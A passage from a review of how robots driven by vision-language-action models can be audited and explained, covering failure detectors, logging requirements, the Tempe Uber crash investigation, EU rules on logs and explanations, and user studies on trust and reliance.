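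The progress probe's reported average over the six tasks is 0.78, the highest of any detector tested. But its six separate scores average only 0.72, so the reported figure may come from pooling all the tasks. When the separate scores are averaged, a version of FAIL-Detect, which looks for unusual activations, does better, at 0.76. On tasks outside the detectors' training data, the progress probe led clearly, with 0.81 compared with 0.69. Each task had only 20 rollouts, so all these figures are rough.

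How useful an alarm is also depends on how often the robot fails. If a robot failed in 20 of 1,000 runs, then at the simulated rates the detector would catch about 13 of the failures and raise 49 false alarms in the other 980 runs. Only about one alarm in five would be real, so people might start to ignore the alarms.

*VLA-FAIL* (2026) combines two other signals: whether the last layer's activations are unlike those from the training data, and whether successive action chunks agree where they overlap in time. The second signal detects erratic behaviour and needs only the proposed motions, so a customer who receives whole chunks from a cloud service could compute it without the weights.

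A detector's alarm shows that something is probably wrong, but not what. The progress probe would raise the same alarm for a robot that couldn't find the cup and one that had dropped it. Its main use in an audit may be to mark which few seconds of a long log to examine.

### What a log has to hold

To reconstruct a decision, an investigator has to recreate everything that influenced it. *SoK* (Gong, Chen and colleagues, 2026), a review of security research on robots, divides a robot with a large AI model into seven components. The list works well as a checklist for logging, although it was not designed for that.

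| Component | What the log has to hold | An error it could reveal |
|---|---|---|
| Perception | The images, depth and joint readings that entered the network, with times | Glare, or a depth camera that returned zeros |
| Planning | The command and any written plan or subtask | A plan that names the wrong shelf |
| Policy | The model version, the starting noise or random seed, edits to activations, and all proposed motions with their scores | A steering filter that nobody approved |
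| Motion control | The chosen motion before and after the safety filter | A filter that stopped the arm early |
| Execution | The motor commands and the measured movement | A slipping joint |
| Middleware (the software that passes messages between parts) | The order and delay of messages | An image that arrived half a second late |
| Cloud services and other outside systems | Each reply and the version of the model that sent it | A model that the provider replaced overnight |

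The images take up the most space. Three camera views of 224 by 224 pixels, stored uncompressed ten times a second, come to about 16 gigabytes an hour. Ordinary video compression would shrink them but alter the pixels, so the network would get slightly different inputs in the replay than in the original run. The log doesn't need to include the activations, because the investigator can recompute them from the inputs and weights. Logs from a home robot contain hours of pictures of the household, so the owner may reasonably object to keeping them for long.

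An auditor can first check the log by replaying the run. If the network outputs the recorded motion again, the records are probably complete. If it outputs a different motion, something unrecorded influenced the run, such as other weights or an edit to the activations, though small differences can also arise when different hardware rounds numbers differently. Comparing the commanded and measured movements then shows whether the fault was in the network or in the arm.

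A faithful replay confirms that the recorded inputs and the model's weights produce the error, but not which input was responsible. An auditor has to change an input and run the model again to find that out, so a log is most useful when it comes with a working copy of the model.

Keeping that copy is difficult. In *Governable Individuals*, Qin, Luan and colleagues (2026) note that if a robot keeps learning, a version name or a hash of its weights (a short code computed from them) no longer identifies it after the first update. A cloud provider can also replace a model without changing its name. Qin, Luan and colleagues know of no documented robot incident with this cause. Behavioural tests can detect a replacement only if it behaves differently on those tests.

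Qin and colleagues propose to identify the robot by a signed contract instead of its weights. The contract states what the robot may do, which body it may use and who may update it. Software checks the effect of each proposed action against the contract and adds permitted actions to a signed record. The robot can learn new skills within these limits, but extending the limits requires the operator's signature. Their example is a system they built themselves, and they acknowledge that containment depends on correctly classifying each action's effects. An auditor could use the record to see what the robot had permission to do at the time of an accident, but would still need the weights from that day to replay the accident.

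### The crash in Tempe

Investigators can learn a lot about a crash from good records. In March 2018, an Uber test car driving itself at night in Tempe, Arizona, struck and killed Elaine Herzberg as she pushed a bicycle across the road. In its 2019 report, the US National Transportation Safety Board used the car's data to reconstruct the final seconds before the crash.

The car's radar detected Herzberg 5.6 seconds before the impact. The software then switched between labelling her as a vehicle, an unknown object and a bicycle. Each time the label changed, it discarded her earlier positions, so it could not predict that she would walk into the car's path. It detected the danger 1.2 seconds before the impact but then suppressed braking for one second, because Uber had added a delay to stop false alarms from causing hard braking. The designers had also not accounted for pedestrians crossing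 outside a crosswalk. The board found that the probable cause was the safety driver's failure to watch the road because she was distracted by her phone, and that Uber's inadequate safety management contributed.

The investigators could identify the discarded positions and the delay because engineers had written both rules and the label was a named quantity in the data. These findings apply to other streets, since the software would have lost track of any object whose label kept changing. The investigators could conclude that the rest of the software handled the switch from "vehicle" to "bicycle" badly without knowing why the network made it.

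If a VLA had been driving, the records would have contained the images and the planned path but perhaps no label. They might have included written reasoning, which may or may not have influenced the path. The board could still have established that the driver was distracted and that Uber's supervision was poor, because neither finding depends on the network. But the board would have had much more trouble finding a design fault as specific as the discarded positions.

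### What the rules require

European law will require some of these records and a degree of transparency, but none of the main rules for robots requires a network's internals to be interpretable.

The EU's AI Act requires systems that it classifies as high-risk to be able to record events automatically throughout their lifetime, including events that help to identify risks (*Article 12*, European Commission website). The article doesn't specify that robots must log sensor data, random seeds or model versions, so a log could comply and still be useless for replaying a robot's behavior. Companies that use high-risk systems must keep any logs they control for at least six months, according to *Obligations on deployers* by the law firm Taylor Wessing.

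Article 13, in the European Commission's text, requires a system to be transparent enough for its users to interpret its output and use it appropriately. The system's instructions must describe its ability to provide information that helps explain its output, but only "where applicable", so a developer whose system has no such ability could argue there is nothing to describe. Article 14 requires that people can oversee the system, interpret its output correctly and stop it. It mentions interpretation tools, but only those that are available.

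The US standards institute NIST comes closer to demanding faithful explanations. In a report that Casper and colleagues quote, it says that an explanation should correctly reflect the reason for the output. But this is a principle for developers, not a legal duty.

None of the high-risk duties in the European Union's AI Act applies yet. *Regulation (EU) 2026/1744* (2026), adopted in July, postponed them because technical standards and national authorities were not ready. They now start on 2 December 2027 for sensitive uses listed in the Act, such as biometric identification, and on 2 August 2028 for AI in regulated products.

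Under the same regulation, the duties on logging, transparency and oversight will no longer apply directly to robots that count as machinery. Instead, the European Commission must add matching requirements to the EU's machinery rules, to apply by 2 August 2028. EUROGIP's *Machinery Regulation 2023/1230*, a commentary by a French organisation for workplace insurance and safety, says the aim is to reorganise the duties rather than remove them, and the effect will depend on what the Commission writes. The Commission must reflect the provisions on the manufacturer's logs and on reporting serious incidents, among others. It isn't required to reflect the article that makes companies using a system keep its logs, so that duty may not carry over.

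It is also uncertain which robot policies will count as high-risk. One way a policy can qualify is as a safety component, meaning a part that is intended to prevent harm or whose failure endangers people or property. According to the new regulation's introduction, AI intended only for automation or convenience does not perform a safety function. A manufacturer could therefore argue that its kitchen robot's safety component is the speed limiter, not the VLA. An inspector could reply that a VLA endangers people if it pours boiling water in the wrong place, whatever its intended purpose.

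The European Union's machinery rules, *Regulation (EU) 2023/1230* (2023), apply from 20 January 2027 and include requirements for machines with "self-evolving behaviour". Such a machine must stay within its defined task and movement space, and people must be able to correct it at all times. It must also record data about its software's safety-related decisions, and the data must remain available for a year. People could dispute whether "self-evolving" covers a VLA whose weights stay fixed after sale.

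This regulation also comes closest to creating a right to an explanation from a robot. Where relevant, a self-evolving machine must show its operators, in a way they can understand, what it is going to do and why. But the regulation does not require the stated reason to be the real cause of the action. A robot could comply by displaying "I am moving the cup because the shelf is full", even if replacing that sentence with gibberish would not change its motion.

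ISO 10218:2025, the international safety standard for industrial robots, has one part on the robot and another on its installation in a workplace. It sets requirements for functions such as emergency stops, speed limits and contact force limits, which have to work whatever motion the controller requests. The standard therefore doesn't require an explanation of a learned policy. It suits a factory robot arm, where most of the danger comes from speed and force, better than a household robot, which it wasn't written for.

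## Whether explanations help people rely on robots correctly

The EU's machinery rules are based on the assumption that operators benefit when a self-evolving machine shows them what it is going to do and why. Researchers have tested versions of this idea on people for about a decade. Their results seem to conflict, partly because some studies measure people's feelings about a robot and others measure their behavior.

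### Trust and appropriate reliance

Trust is an attitude, usually measured with a questionnaire, while reliance is behaviour. People rely on a kitchen robot appropriately if they leave it alone when it would put a cup on the shelf and step in when it would drop the cup. Accepting a wrong action is overreliance, and rejecting a right one is underreliance. According to *Measuring and mitigating overreliance to build human-compatible AI* (2025), overreliance can result from excessive trust, but the relationship between trust and reliance isn't linear.

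To separate the two, researchers have to vary whether the robot is right and whether it explains itself, then count how often people accept right actions and how often they accept wrong ones. The table uses invented numbers to show why they need both counts.

| | Right actions accepted | Wrong actions accepted | Good decisions if the robot is right 50% of the time | Good decisions if it is right 90% of the time |
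|---|---|---|---|---|
| No explanation | 60% | 40% | 60% | 60% |
| Persuasive explanation | 80% | 60% | 60% | 76% |
| Informative explanation | 80% | 20% | 80% | 80% |

Both explanations might raise trust ratings equally. With a reliable robot, even the persuasive one leads to more good decisions, simply because people accept more of the robot's actions overall. But they also accept 50% more wrong actions.

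Ratings can also mislead. *My Actions Speak Louder Than Your Words* (Gurney, Pynadath and Wang, 2023) reanalysed two experiments in which people could follow or ignore a simulated robot's safety advice. The robot's sensor readings and advice followed a fixed script, so outcomes differed only because of people's choices. Yet those who chose better rated the robot as kinder and more principled. *Trust Considerations for Explainable Robots* (2020) sensibly recommends combining a trust scale with a measure of behaviour.

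### Following a robot that has already failed

In 2016, Paul Robinette and colleagues at Georgia Tech had 26 people follow a guide robot through a building, then set off fire alarms and released artificial smoke. All 26 followed the robot in the apparent emergency, including the 13 who had watched it navigate badly minutes earlier. Thirteen people is a small sample, but it would be unlikely for all of them to follow the robot if the true rate were below about 79%. Computerworld (2016) reported that without the emergency, participants did not trust a robot that had made mistakes. People can therefore lose trust in a robot after seeing it fail, yet still follow it under pressure.

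*Overtrust in AI Recommendations About Whether or Not to Kill* (Holbrook, Holman and colleagues, 2024) reports two experiments with 558 people in total. Participants in a simulated drone mission judged whether targets were enemies or civilians, heard a robot's opinion and could then change their answer. The robot's opinions were random, and the researchers had warned participants that the opinions could be wrong. According to UC Merced, Holbrook's university, about two-thirds of participants changed their minds when the robot disagreed, and accuracy fell from about 70% to about 50%.

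People may rely on a robot even when they suspect it is faulty. In *Who Should I Believe?* (2025), a home healthcare robot contradicted a person's memory, and many participants who suspected a malfunction were still likely to follow its recommendation. An explanation would help such people only if it made them rely on the robot less, and one that just raised their trust would make their decisions worse.

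### Explanations that improved decisions

One of the experiments that Gurney and colleagues reanalysed varied both the robot's ability and its explanations. Participants searched 24 dangerous locations with a robot that went in first and reported whether they needed protective gear. One version of the robot was always right, while another had a faulty camera that missed threats such as armed people and was right 80% of the time. Depending on the condition, the robot gave no explanation, stated its confidence, or reported the readings of two or three sensors.

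When the robot was faulty, better explanations were associated with better decisions. The sensor reports may have helped because people could compare them. If the camera shows no gunmen but the microphone picks up threats, people can tell that something is wrong. A statement like "I think the place is safe" gives them nothing to compare. People rated the flawless robot higher but did not necessarily make better decisions with it.

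Explanations can also help people repair a failure. In *Explainable AI for Robot Failures*, Das, Banerjee and Chernova (2021) showed 70 non-experts a simulated robot that got stuck while moving objects in a kitchen. Participants had to identify the cause and choose a remedy, first without help and then, in most groups, with an explanation. The explanation "Robot could not find the object" helped less than one that added that the object was hidden from view. The best explanations also included the last step the robot had completed.

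The explanations in this experiment, however, practically contained the answer and were always true. False ones might have led people to the wrong remedy just as efficiently. In a second experiment with 41 people, a neural network wrote the explanations, and Das and colleagues call them as effective as their own. But each group had only 12 to 15 people, so the experiment could easily have missed a moderate difference.

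### Explanations that mainly persuaded

The opposing view is that fluent text makes people accept an output whether or not it is right. In *Fostering Appropriate Reliance on Large Language Models* (2025), Kim, Wortman Vaughan and colleagues found that explanations increased reliance on a language model's answers, including wrong ones. Noticing inconsistencies in an explanation could reduce overreliance.

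In *Evaluating the False Trust Engendered by LLM Explanations*, Palod, Biswas and Kambhampati (2026) compared several kinds of explanation. Participants judged whether a language model's answers to science and mathematics problems were correct. Most of the problems were too hard for them to solve themselves. Each person saw eight answers, half of them wrong, and earned a bonus for every correct judgement. Each condition had 25 participants.

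| What people saw with the answer | Right answers accepted | Wrong answers accepted |
|---|---|---|
| Nothing | 60.4% | 54.2% |
| The model's reasoning trace | 75.0% | 54.0% |
| A summary of the trace | 66.0% | 51.0% |
| An argument that the answer is right | 74.0% | 58.0% |
| Arguments for and against the answer | 67.7% | 46.9% |

Palod and colleagues' figures only partly support their conclusion that reasoning traces and one-sided arguments are "persuasive but not informative". The trace raised acceptance of right answers by almost 15 percentage points and left acceptance of wrong ones unchanged, which is an improvement. The one-sided argument raised acceptance of wrong answers by about four points, and the two-sided argument lowered it by about seven. With roughly 100 judgements of wrong answers per condition, chance could explain either change. Presenting both sides is promising, but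 the experiment is too small to establish that it works.

Participants were poor judges of how useful the explanations were. They called the one-sided argument helpful in 83.0% of cases and the reasoning trace in only 56.5%, although a separate model had written the argument afterwards. When people found a trace helpful, they accepted 86.7% of the answers and judged 55.8% correctly, compared with 66.7% judged correctly when they didn't find it helpful.

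These were answers on a screen. Studies of language-model explanations for robots have relied more on ratings:

- *Evaluating Human Trust in LLM-Based Planners* (2025) reports that trust depended on whether the plans were correct, and that adding explanations made no significant difference.
- In *Navigation Explainability for Object Avoidance with LLMs for Assistive Robots* (2026), a study of a robot guide dog, people who were more satisfied with its explanations also trusted it more. That correlation would be just as strong if they were satisfied with false explanations.
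- *Model Reconciliation through Explainability and Collaborative Recovery in Assistive Robotics* (2026) tested whether explanations of failures and suggested remedies were accurate. Between 78% and 100% were, depending on the test, but the effect on users is left to future work.

An experiment with scripted sentences suggests that trust ratings may depend little on an explanation's content. In *Oops, I Did It Again (But I Know It)*, Tabatabaei, Kostakos and Johal (2026) had 54 people solve puzzles with a real one-armed robot that sometimes froze, misplaced a piece or failed to grasp one. Afterwards the robot said nothing, said vaguely that something might have gone wrong, or named the error and, where possible, corrected it. After misplaced pieces and failed grasps, both kinds of admission led to higher trust than silence. The specific admission did not lead to significantly higher trust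 than the vague one, although only the vague one left any repair to the person.

### True explanations and false ones

*What Did My Car Say?* (Kaufman, Broukhim and colleagues, 2024) compared true and false explanations by showing 232 people videos of a simulated self-driving car with three versions of its explanation. In one scene, the car braked for a pedestrian. It said that it was braking for a pedestrian, that it was braking for a cyclist, or that it was merging right because of a cyclist. The driving was identical and correct in all three versions.

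| Measure | True explanation | False reason | False action and reason |
|---|---|---|---|
| Comfort relying on the car (0–10) | 4.59 | 3.48 | 2.71 |
| Confidence in its driving (0–10) | 5.16 | 3.68 | 2.84 |
| Would rather rely on the car than take control | 36.5% | 24.3% | 16.0% |

People noticed the false explanations, but they could see the pedestrian, and each person saw all three versions of a scene. Being able to compare explanations matters a good deal. *Why Would You Suggest That?* (Sharma, Siu and colleagues, 2024) found that false explanations lowered trust when people ranked responses side by side. Palod and colleagues report that the same study found no such difference when people saw each response alone, as a robot's user normally would.

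The car also never drove badly, so the experiment could reveal underreliance but not overreliance. Whether the lower confidence was a mistake depends on how the car produces its text. If the text reflects what the controller detected, confusing a pedestrian with a cyclist is a good reason to trust the car less. But if a separate part of the network writes the text and it doesn't affect the driving, the error is little evidence of how the car will handle the next turn.

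### Uncertainty, checking and timing

The two positions are compatible if explanations help mainly by giving people a way to tell good actions from bad. *Enhancing Understanding of Language Models with Varied Explanations* (2026) divides the remedies for overreliance into two main groups, those that get people to weigh the evidence themselves and those that indicate how certain the model is.

Sheidlower, Huang and colleagues (2026), in *How Users Understand Robot Foundation Model Performance through Task Success Rates*, tested the effect of telling people how uncertain a robot's success is, using real robot evaluations, including some of OpenVLA. The analysis covered 101 non-experts. Before watching a robot attempt each of 16 tasks, they saw some combination of its estimated success rate, a likely way it could fail, and the same two facts about a similar task. Only the estimated success rate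 significantly improved their predictions, which were right 61.9% of the time when they saw it.

That is a modest result. The robots succeeded in about 66% of attempts on average, so always predicting success would have done slightly better. Part of the shortfall comes from the scoring, which counted a neutral answer as a prediction of failure. On the other hand, the "estimates" were the measured success rates, and a robot's own estimates would probably be less accurate.

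Most participants thought the descriptions of likely failures were useful, but the descriptions did not improve their predictions. Such descriptions might still help in a way the study did not measure. For example, someone who knows that a robot tends to release cups too early can watch the gripper at that moment.

Even accurate confidence estimates may not be enough to help people decide when to step in. Palod and colleagues cite an earlier experiment in which confidence scores brought people's trust closer to the system's accuracy but did not improve their decisions. If a robot reports 80% confidence before every attempt, its user has no reason to step in on one attempt rather than another. The estimate has to drop when the robot is about to fail, which is difficult for the failure detectors built so far.

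Whether people can check an explanation probably matters more than how it is worded. A person can check "the shelf is full" by looking at the shelf, but can't easily check "my grip is secure". Das and colleagues found explanations especially valuable for failures inside the robot, which people could not see, but a false explanation would also be hardest to catch in those cases. Attribution maps are similarly hard to check, because users have no independent way to find out which parts of the scene influenced the network.

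An explanation can prevent a mistake only if it arrives early enough for someone to check it before the robot acts. If "the cup is above the shelf, release it" appears half a second before the gripper opens, nobody has time to look at the shelf. In *Effective Explanations for Belief-Desire-Intention Robots* (2025), a survey of 33 people, participants were more likely to want an explanation when a robot's behaviour surprised them. Explaining only on request would therefore work for surprising behaviour, but it would miss wrong actions that look normal, such as placing drain cleaner on a low shelf.

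Robots could also adapt their explanations to the user. *Adjust for Trust* (2025) proposes giving supporting explanations when a user's trust is low, so that these users don't reject good advice and others don't become more credulous. The robot would need a reliable way to measure trust, and it should not persuade a distrustful user to let it continue when it is about to fail.

### Trained operators and rare failures

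Most participants in these studies were students, crowd workers or other members of the public. Das and colleagues wanted novices, so they excluded ten people who had diagnosed every failure correctly without an explanation. A safety engineer might notice that a sensor report is impossible, or might trust a familiar technical phrase too readily. In *TalkWithMachines*, Abbas and Beleznai (2024) expect text about a robot's internal state to give industrial operators a clearer view of its intentions, but their experiments examine control and perception in a simulator, not operators' decisions.

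Laboratory robots also fail much more often than a useful product could. Half of the answers were wrong in the experiment by Palod and colleagues, and the robot failed in three of the six puzzles that Tabatabaei and colleagues used. If a household robot fails once in 100 attempts, a person who watches 16 attempts has an 85% chance of seeing no failure. Half-hour sessions are also too short to test whether somebody who has read 500 true explanations will still check the next one.

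Videos and simulations also make stepping in easier. A participant can reject an action by clicking a button, whereas a person at home has to put down what they are doing and reach towards a moving arm. A more realistic experiment would give trained and untrained people the same robot for several weeks. The robot would fail rarely, and some of its explanations would be true while others would be plausible but false. Researchers would record every time someone stopped the robot and what it would have done otherwise. They could use harmless errors, such as putting a plastic cup on the wrong shelf, but the results might not apply to an emergency like the one in the smoke-filled building.
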